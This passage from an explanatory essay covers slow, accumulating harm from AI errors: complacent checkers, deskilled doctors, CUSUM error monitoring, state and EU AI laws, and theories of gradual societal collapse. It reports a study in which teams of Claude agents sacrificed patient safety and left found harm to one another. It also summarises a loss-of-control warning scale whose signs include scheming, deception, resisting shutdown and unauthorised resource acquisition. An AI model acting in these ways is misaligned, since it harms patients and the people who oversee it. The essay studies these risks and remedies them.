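- *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without any.

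An older experiment, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that experience helps people catch AI errors. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time, compared with 46% for the most experienced. When the rating was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time.

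Most of these studies lasted hours or days, and the advice participants received was wrong far more often than a company would accept. In Dratsch's experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggested ratings were wrong. The studies are good evidence that people follow bad advice, but weaker evidence about what happens to someone who has checked a reliable system every day for three years. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are beginning to worry about such workers.

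Complacency also distorts the figures an office uses to detect problems. Suppose the true error rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, while staff become less careful and catch 30% of the errors instead of 40%. The recorded error rate falls from 0.40% to 0.36%, so the manager sees an improvement.

### Loss of skill

A person can check a machine's work only if they can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken this ability comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, which began using AI routinely in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

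Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from before the introduction of AI with 648 that doctors performed without AI after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

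Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, they randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. This makes it less likely that the examinations without AI were the harder ones.

But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or never use it, so anything else that changed at the centres over those months, such as workload, could have contributed to the drop. The study also involved only one AI system, as The Decoder notes. And a few months is a short time for doctors who have done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the markings were missing, which would still be bad for patients but probably easier to reverse. The researchers did not measure whether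 the detection rate recovered.

The doctors would have had little chance of noticing. Detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 840 colonoscopies in each period, according to the sample-size formula, but each doctor contributed an average of about 42 before AI was introduced and 34 after. Only someone who combined the results of many doctors could see the change.

### Normalization of deviance

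Sometimes people have the data and see the problem, but come to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The cause was a rubber seal in a joint of one of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would never damage these seals, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, investigated and concluded that the seals could survive much worse damage, so they classified the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on later flights fell within what they had already accepted, and when the damage was worse, they analysed it and extended the limit. By 1985 gas had reached a backup seal, but the shuttle kept flying.

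The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting because the forecast was far colder than the weather at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. The discussion had focused on flights with damaged seals, which had launched in both warm and cold weather. Including the undamaged flights would have made the pattern clear. All four launches with seals below 65°F (18°C) had damage, compared with only three of about 20 warmer launches.

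Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people had blamed them for knowingly breaking those rules to keep to the schedule. Each decision seemed reasonable given the one before it, and the paperwork for each flight recorded the seals as an acceptable risk. A standard that slips with an explanation at each step is harder to challenge than a number that nobody has examined.

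A company could accept AI errors in the same way. An insurer might find that its model misjudges 2% of claims, decide that this is tolerable, and then treat 3% as a slightly worse version of a known problem. Bad news may also be softened as it moves up the organisation. In a survey of transformation and AI projects described by CMOtech UK, 24% of UK respondents said this happens, and 23% said staff stay quiet about programmes they believe are failing. But Vaughan, like Barry Turner, started from a disaster. Organisations accept many small departures from their standards that never lead to one, and those cases are rarely studied.

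### AI agents that leave problems to each other

Companies might have AI agents check each other to avoid human complacency, but teams of agents can develop a similar problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models, and every agent in a team ran on the same model.

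One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. These goals conflict, so the experiment measured which one the agents sacrificed. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average cost is $1,445 per patient.

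Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team of the same model did on another task.

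To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often and discovered harm less often. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, after experiments in which bystanders were less likely to help when others were present. It statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. It explained the gap less well in the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model.

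Each agent's behaviour was fairly sensible on its own. Developers train agents to stay within their instructions, and a programmer who rewrites everyone else's code can do harm too. Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. In the sepsis task, a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. Adding a written safety document brought the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy overall.

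The study covered only Claude models, and its tasks forced a choice that real projects can sometimes avoid. It also used one-off projects, so it cannot show whether a safety lead would stay alert after months of uneventful work.

### Checking that still works

Poor checking can be avoided. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found more cancers without more false alarms. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so a person had a chance to spot any cancer the AI system failed to flag.

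Warnings can also help. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people worked with a biased AI system on a simulated medical task, and those warned that it could make mistakes picked up less of its bias. The participants were not medical experts, so the result may not carry over to doctors. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* likewise checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, so an office that knows its error rate should probably tell its checkers.

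Another method is to make errors more common for the person looking for them. Airport security systems insert images of fictitious weapons into luggage scans, then tell screeners whether they caught them. This keeps the screeners searching and measures how many threats they miss. An office could plant mistakes in the same way, as Biro and colleagues did in their study of doctors. The drawback is more false alarms, which also rose in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* when targets became more common.

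Checkers also need to review cases that an AI system doesn't select for them. In the food aid simulation, combining AI flags with ordinary review of the unflagged cases did better than reviewing only the flagged ones. Even when the AI missed more errors, 25 jurisdictions met the target with the combined method, compared with 17 using AI flags alone. But under the combined method, nobody reviewed a flagged case again after one person had looked at it, so any error that person failed to correct stayed in the system.

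## How slow failures can be detected and reversed

An office can notice a small rise in errors much sooner if it keeps a running total than if it judges each week separately. The British statistician E. S. Page published the standard method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. Factories use it to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment, and it also works for AI errors if someone counts them.

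### A running total of errors

Each week, the office updates a total, S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k).

Here xₜ is the number of errors in week t, m is the normal number, and k is an allowance that keeps small excesses in ordinary weeks from adding up. S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a month with few errors does not offset later ones. When S passes a limit h, the office investigates.

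Suppose an office checks 1,000 cases a week, normally finds 10 errors and wants to notice a rise to 13. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends setting k to half the rise, which is 1.5 here. The office sets h at 15.7, or about five standard deviations. Each week it adds the new errors to the total and subtracts 11.5. In this invented example, the error rate rises after week 2:

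| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 12 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 12 | 15 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| S | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 7 | 10.5 | 9 | 11.5 | 13 | 13.5 | 17 |

The alarm goes off in week 12, although no week had more than 16 errors. The total, S, also gives an estimate of the new error rate. It has been above zero for ten weeks, so the office is now finding about 10 + 1.5 + 17/10 = 13.2 errors a week.

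On average, the alarm would come about 10 weeks after such a rise. If the office instead waited for a single week with at least 20 errors, which is more than three standard deviations above normal, it would wait about 23 weeks. The running total also causes fewer false alarms, roughly one every nine years instead of one every six. A fixed weekly limit catches a large jump slightly faster, so many organisations use both.

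These figures hold only if the office knows its normal error rate. If the normal number is really 11 a week, the same chart will raise a false alarm about every 15 months. The figures also depend on errors being independent. If errors within each week had a correlation of 0.01, the office would have to set a much higher limit to avoid constant false alarms, and would then take about a year to notice the rise.

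England's National Health Service has used CUSUM to monitor hospital deaths since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at Imperial College London tracks 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts. The team compares deaths with the number expected from patients' age, illnesses and other risks. One of the team's early alerts helped start the investigation into Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

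Hospitals hear of an alert only about three months after the total crosses the limit, and the system also produces false alarms. Each chart has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm per year, but with more than 16,000 charts, chance could explain up to 49 of the 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013. The risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert. Cecil and colleagues caution that this does not prove the alerts worked, because unusually bad results tend to improve anyway and some hospitals may have acted before they heard from the team.

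Published examples of CUSUM monitoring AI systems in daily use are harder to find. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) tested CUSUM on a model's inputs instead of its errors. They simulated a hospital that sends 100 chest X-rays a day to an AI system, and raised the share of images of the wrong kind from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. CUSUM detected the increase within two days.

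Monitoring inputs is fast because it needs no ground truth, but a change in the inputs does not always cause errors. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider, monitors the inputs to a model that predicts patients' risk of hospitalisation. In mid-2023 the monitor detected a shift in the results of one blood test. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), such a shift could have affected the predictions if the model had given that test more weight.

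### Random audits

To count errors, somebody has to look for them in cases that nobody has complained about. Doctors cannot do this as they work because they see alerts one patient at a time, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. An office can instead have staff check a random sample of all its decisions.

The main drawback of random audits is the labour they require. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 checks a week take 167 hours, which is full-time work for four or five people. With only 100 checks a week, the office would take about a year to notice the rise from 1.0% to 1.3%. Random audits are also bad at finding rare errors. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 cases would appear in a weekly sample of 1,000 only about once every ten weeks, so an office worried about a particular disastrous error should also search for it directly.

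Some companies use AI "judges", models that grade other models' work, to check more cases than people could. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the appeal with one company's software, which drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. But the paper also cites a test in which judges passed at least 89% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. It recommends that clinicians review a random sample of the cases a judge did not flag, without seeing the judge's verdict.

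Abou Mrad and colleagues also suggest using CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge. An alarm could mean a change in the judge, in the system it grades, or in the hospital's mix of patients. Having the judge regrade a fixed set of old cases can help to tell these causes apart. The article does not report a hospital that has tried all of these proposals.

Many hospitals do less than this. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that 58.1% of hospitals monitored or evaluated their models after introducing them in 2024. The share of hospitals using generative AI then rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Hospitals with the least money may be checking the least, since *Moving beyond the benchmarks* notes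 that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to test models on their own patients.

### Comparison groups

An audit shows how often a system is wrong, but not whether people would have done better. To find that out, an organisation has to handle some randomly chosen cases without the system. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions* describes a similar approach at the Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah in 2020. The institute randomly divided 1,236 patients between a "hold out" group, used to measure a risk model's accuracy, and a "deliverable" group, used to measure its accuracy in practice.

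Banks can use comparison groups to learn about the applicants they refuse. In the earlier example, a stricter model turned away 1,000 extra applicants, of whom 120 would have defaulted. Suppose the bank lends to 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random. About 12 will default, and the bank can estimate that between 6% and 18% of the whole group would have defaulted. If each default costs $5,000, the experiment costs about $60,000, minus the interest that the other borrowers pay. Some lenders run such tests, but they rarely publish the results.

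One objection to withholding a model from some patients in order to monitor its effects is that one group gets worse treatment. This is easiest to justify when nobody knows which group that is, as at the start of the Swedish breast screening trial. Once a hospital has good evidence that a model saves lives, it can hardly withhold the model from a tenth of its patients just for monitoring.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examines a less demanding alternative, monitoring the model only on patients who received standard care. This works best if treatment decisions do not keep out of this group the kinds of patient for whom the model has become much less accurate. With any comparison group, staff may also have lost some of their skill by using AI for their other cases, which would make the system look better than it is.

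### Results by group

An average can hide a large rise in errors for a small group of people, so organisations also need separate results for different groups. PACS-AI, an open platform for running AI on hospital images, reports each model's accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and imaging method, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026).

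The office has to sample small groups more heavily, because a random sample of 1,000 cases will include only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the total. If it keeps 20 charts that each give one false alarm every nine years, it will also get about two false alarms a year. Recording the groups may mean collecting sensitive information such as ethnicity.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on companies that build the largest AI models, but these laws mainly concern catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring somebody to watch for slow harm.

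| Law | Main duty | Start | Would many small harms trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Almost never |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Almost never |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of large developers | Audits from 2028 | No, although an auditor might notice them |
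| EU AI Act | Monitor high-risk systems while they are in use | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if they show that a system breaks the Act's rules |

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise "from a single incident", so 2,000 separate mistakes costing $1 million each would not count. An AI model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evaded control.

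The threshold is much lower for one kind of critical safety incident, a loss of control, which counts if it causes any death or bodily injury. The law does not define loss of control. Read broadly, the term might include a death caused by a model that nobody was properly supervising, but the developer would report only that death, not the total harm from its model. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers also narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, which excludes many near misses.

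New York's law uses the same four kinds of incident. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new state office can write further rules, though it is unclear whether these could cover smaller harms added together. In both states, the reporting form must include the incident's date, which a slow failure may not have.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors don't have to wait for an incident, so they could uncover a pattern of small failures. But the law covers only the developers, and most of the evidence of wrong refusals or faulty medical notes is in the files of the insurers and hospitals that use their models.

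The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that decide on public benefits, assess borrowers or set health insurance prices. A company that supplies such a system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. If the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy, the company must correct, disable or withdraw it. A company could therefore be obliged to act on a large number of small errors even if none was serious alone.

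The EU AI Act does not set a maximum error rate, and each company writes its own monitoring plan. A supplier also depends on its customers to find out which outputs were correct. Most customer service bots and stock-counting tools are not high-risk, so the Act's monitoring rules do not cover them. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

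### Incident databases and warning levels

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It has been online since 2020 and relies mostly on news reports, which its editors group into incidents. It is useful for checking whether a failure has happened before at another company. It is less useful for measuring slow harm, because it contains only what someone noticed and reported. Robodebt's hundreds of thousands of debts can appear as a single incident, just like one chatbot's wrong answer. Like the FDA's reports on medical devices, the database cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

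The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has proposed a warning scale for loss of control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The level depends mainly on where these signs appear and how often:

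| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, with measurable harm or deliberate concealment |
| 5 | Controls no longer work and harm occurs on a large scale |

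The scale also has a threshold beyond which people cannot restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they write that all seven signs have appeared in research and real use. By their definitions, this seems to mean at least level 2.

The report's scale would miss many slow failures, even though the report predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually. The report covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes Robodebt and Epic's sepsis model. An ordinary mistake such as a wrong refund may not fit any of the seven signs, and the scale has no rule for adding up small losses. However, one of the report's examples does involve counting small errors, in a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code.

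### Correcting past decisions

Switching off a faulty system does not correct the decisions it has already made. To correct them, an organisation has to know which ones the fault affected. PACS-AI records every input and output, along with the time, the model's version and how the clinician used the result. If a hospital with such a log finds a fault in one version, it can list the patients whose images that version analysed. Without a log, it might have to reopen every case from the period.

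Some harm cannot be reversed even with perfect records. A benefits agency can refund what people paid on a false debt, but an insurer cannot go back and provide the nursing care a patient needed two years ago.

### Keeping staff and older systems ready

The organisation also needs another way to do the work. The cheapest is usually an older version of the software, but it has to be tested first. An older model may have become less accurate since it was replaced, or its supplier may have withdrawn it. Going back can also spread the fault, as it did when Knight Capital's staff removed new code from seven working servers. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend deciding before release which results would lead a hospital to return to the old version. They also want hospitals to test the fallback in advance, because switching off an AI judge can remove a safeguard.

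If the old software is no good either, people have to do the work. Suppose an agency once had 100 clerks, and each trained clerk can train two new ones every six months. If it kept ten clerks, it could get back to 100 in a little over a year. With only one, it would need more than two years. With none, it would first have to find somebody who still knew the job.

Those ten clerks would cost $600,000 a year at $60,000 each. They could decide a tenth of the cases by hand, which would keep them in practice and give the agency a comparison group.

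Other industries already try to preserve the skills people need when computer systems fail. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because overusing autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover from an emergency. US hospitals must have a plan for treating patients when their electronic records fail. But those plans are mostly for outages of hours or days, whereas an agency that gives up a faulty AI system might have to work without it for a year.

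Competition makes it hard for a company to keep such a reserve. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a company will have to abandon its software, and that the ten clerks would then save it $6 million. The reserve is worth $300,000 a year to the company, half of its $600,000 cost. If the clerks would also spare customers $10 million in losses, the total benefit is $800,000 a year, more than the reserve costs. But the company pays the whole cost, and a competitor without a reserve can charge less in every year that nothing goes wrong.

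Competition can also lead companies to bring back human workers. Klarna went back to hiring human customer service agents partly because the quality of its service had fallen. But customers can only punish errors they notice. Public agencies have no competitors, but their budgets put them under similar pressure to cut costs.

If a rule makes every company pay for a safeguard, no company is at a disadvantage for doing so. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. But the plan can be to switch to another software supplier, so a bank can comply without keeping anyone who knows how to assess a loan by hand.

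## Weakened institutions and sudden collapse

An agency that has lost its trained clerks can borrow some from another agency, unless that agency has lost its clerks too. Kasirzadeh describes a world in which AI has weakened so many institutions that they can no longer make up for each other's failures, and a fairly modest crisis leads to permanent collapse.

### Two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh writes about existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or suffers a decline from which it never recovers. Her "accumulative hypothesis" is that AI could cause such an outcome through a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Even a terrible collapse would not count as existential if society rebuilt itself within 20 years.

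The more familiar "decisive hypothesis" is about abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. In a well-known thought experiment, such a system aims to make as many paperclips as possible, so it kills everyone who might switch it off. In a 2020 passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that together do great harm.

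This contrast is slightly overstated, because earlier writers on existential risk had also considered slow routes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that evolutionary pressures might erode humanity's core values over a long time. The paper also describes a permanent loss of human influence that does not require a collapse.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains a practical difference between the two hypotheses in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. If AI stopped improving before it reached superintelligence, the decisive risk would mostly disappear, but the accumulative risk could remain because it comes from how widely institutions use AI and how closely they depend on each other.

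### Four stages of a collapse

Kasirzadeh borrows four stages from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other. The stages are an initial disturbance, its spread through a network, its amplification, and a sudden transition to a different state.

Suppose a popular AI model underestimates the risk of lending to small hotels. The error spreads when banks sell the loans to pension funds and other banks. Once hotels begin to default, many owners of the loans try to sell them at the same time. The price falls, which forces more owners to sell. The collapse comes when lenders can't tell which banks are sound and stop lending to any of them, so that even healthy businesses cannot pay their staff.

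In the decisive hypothesis, one superintelligence causes the disturbance and can reach almost every part of society. The accumulative hypothesis instead involves many separate AI systems that each disturb a few sectors, and the problems make each other worse. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but assumes that society becomes more fragile overall.

A disturbance can go through the first three stages without causing a lasting transition. After the flash crash of 2010, for example, most share prices recovered within the hour.

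### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and attackers use networks of hijacked household devices against power grids.

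Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets and lead to riots, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. AI systems whose errors used to be minor now make more serious ones in these unfamiliar conditions, which disrupts hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

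The scenario takes years to develop but still ends in a dramatic attack, on a day survivors could name. Much of the earlier harm comes from misuse and surveillance. Propagandists, criminals and governments mostly get what they want from their AI systems, and the systems that replace workers do their jobs well. Ordinary errors matter mainly after the blackouts begin. Wrong insurance refusals or faulty medical notes might weaken trust in institutions before then, but the scenario doesn't show that they could weaken it enough.

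It is also unclear whether such a collapse would be a loss of control over AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies Kasirzadeh's idea as "gradual or accumulative loss of control", but its worked example is about AI taking people's jobs. In the perfect storm, the blackouts would presumably shut down many AI systems. People would lose the ability to run their own societies, whether or not they could still switch off the remaining AI systems.

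Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's societies are much more closely connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect crises to spread, but a weaker one to expect them to be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years and connections between countries also helped to distribute vaccines.

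A separate analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), insists that anyone who predicts a permanent loss must explain why realistic routes to recovery would stay closed. For dangers that involve a catastrophe, it separates the risk into two factors:

risk of permanent loss = chance of a catastrophe × chance that recovery fails.

If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% and recovery failed in one case in 20, the risk of permanent loss would be 0.5%. Evidence that AI errors make blackouts or bank failures more likely would raise the estimated chance of a catastrophe, but it would not show that recovery is less likely. Kasirzadeh's scenario gives reasons why recovery would be difficult, such as distrust and war, but no evidence that it would be impossible.

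### A simple model of a threshold

Kasirzadeh describes the threshold for collapse in words and calls for computer simulations to test it. A much simpler model can at least show what the idea requires. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Let D be the damage to a society's institutions, from 0, when everything works, to 100, when nothing does. Each year D changes by

a − rD(1 − D/K).

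Here *a* is the new damage each year, and the rest of the formula is repair. In this example the speed of repair, *r*, is 0.4, and the level of damage at which repair stops, *K*, is 100. When damage is 10, institutions repair 3.6 points a year. When damage is 50, they repair 10 points, because there is more to fix. But when damage is 90, they again repair only 3.6 points, because many of the courts, inspectors and engineers who do the repairs have stopped functioning.

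Damage stays constant where repair equals new damage, which happens at two levels:

D = 50 ± √(2500 − 250a).

Damage settles at the lower level. If a shock pushes it above the higher level, repair can no longer keep up and damage keeps growing. The distance between the two levels is therefore the largest shock the society can survive.

| New damage per year (a) | Damage settles at | Damage runs away above | Largest shock survived |
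|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.6 | 85.4 | 70.7 |
| 9 | 34.2 | 65.8 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When new damage rises from 5 to 9 points a year, the usual level of damage is only about 34, so most institutions still work. But the largest shock the society can survive falls from about 71 points to about 32. A blackout that adds 40 points would now cause collapse instead of a temporary crisis. If new damage exceeds 10 points a year, it outpaces repair at every level of damage, and society collapses even without a shock.

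This result depends on the assumption that severe damage reduces the ability to repair. If repair were rD, more damage would always lead to more repair. With 9 points of new damage a year, damage would then return to 22.5 after any shock. A limit on repair alone would not cause a collapse either. If institutions could repair up to 10 points a year however bad things got, they would still recover from any shock, although slowly.

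Even with this assumption, the collapse in the model is slow, and people can reverse it for a long time. If a shock of 35 points hits the society with 9 points of new damage a year, damage takes about 13 years to reach 100. For the first ten years, people could still save the society by cutting new damage back to 5 points a year. A sudden and permanent collapse therefore requires further assumptions, such as a much faster breakdown or some reason why nobody could reduce the new damage.

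### Whether errors get corrected

The best-known AI and automation scandals suggest that repair usually keeps pace with damage. Robodebt and the similar schemes in Michigan and the Netherlands did great harm, but people eventually found the errors, stopped the schemes and paid compensation. Regulators responded to the flash crash with new limits on trading. If small errors normally lead to corrections like these, damage should settle at a low level.

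One weakness of this argument is that a list of scandals can't include errors nobody has discovered. Another is that the corrections depended on courts, journalists, lawyers and skilled staff, whose ability to make repairs could decline. In the model, lowering the speed of repair, r, from 0.4 to 0.22 while new damage stays at 5 points a year cuts the largest survivable shock from 71 to 30. Raising new damage to 9 points a year while r stays at 0.4 has about the same effect. A society could therefore become much more fragile even if its AI systems made no more errors than before.

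There is some evidence that the ability to correct errors can decline. Staff cuts in Michigan made it harder to contest wrongful fraud findings, and doctors in Poland did worse at colonoscopies without AI once they were used to having it. But these are separate cases from different countries, and neither shows that a whole society is losing this ability.

Vredenburgh uses banking to explain why small failures may not lead to reform in time. For decades, looser regulation let banks hold less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortages did little harm and didn't lead to stricter rules. The system seemed sound until reserves were so low that a shock could bring down many banks together. AI could create the same problem if institutions that have trouble with their software can rely on others that seem to be coping.

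Precaution may not prevent this build-up, because each decision adds so little risk. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each consider replacing some staff with the same software. Each hospital can reasonably conclude that its decision will not endanger the country's health care, even if all 1,000 decisions together would. Vredenburgh points out that the usual principle of avoiding serious dangers does not specify whether to judge the decisions one by one or together.

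The banking example is good evidence that fragility can build up unnoticed, but not that the resulting collapse would be permanent. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued many banks, and central banks used stress tests much more, to estimate whether a bank could survive a severe shock. Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests for AI's effects on society. For instance, a health ministry could ask hospitals to work without their AI systems for a day and measure how many patients they could still treat.

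*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that Kasirzadeh considers only feedback that makes the danger worse and ignores people's ability to resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Different laws in the United States, China and the European Union also make a uniform worldwide decline less likely. The criticism is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh does mention corrective feedback that eventually fails, but she explains little in her scenario about why people would let it fail. Jedlička also expects that resistance could cause serious conflicts of its own, so it would not necessarily make society more stable.

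People also have to notice a harm before they can resist it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be acceptable on its own, yet over several months the replies could make the person more suspicious. If the person then became isolated, it would be hard to tell whether the chatbot had caused the isolation or the person had turned to the chatbot out of loneliness. The paper presents this as a possibility to investigate and notes that later replies can also correct earlier mistakes.

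### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take gradual harm seriously but doubt that it will end in collapse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably because factories had to reorganise their work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt.

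In reply to Kasirzadeh, they agree that attention should shift from a sudden AI takeover to problems such as inequality, loss of trust and the decline of the free press. But they point out that her scenario still depends heavily on cyberattackers and other people who intend harm, whereas their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They consider the resulting risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

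Their remedy is resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from failures that nobody can predict in detail. They recommend protecting the free press and fair labour markets, building technical expertise in government, requiring companies to report harmful incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They also favour competition among AI developers, so that fewer companies depend on the same AI model. These measures would help with several of the problems in Kasirzadeh's scenario and, in the model, would raise r, the speed of repair.

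In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan was fairly optimistic about preparedness for catastrophic risks, concluding that "we have work to do but we're on track".

Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media, and their own comparison gives a reason to be less optimistic about slow errors. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful competitor, Waymo. When a car causes an accident, people can usually tell which company built it. Social media companies have faced much less pressure to correct the harms people blame on them, because it is difficult to prove what caused those harms and regulators have been slow to act. A wrong insurance refusal or an omission from a medical note is often more like the social media case, since the person affected may not know that software was involved.

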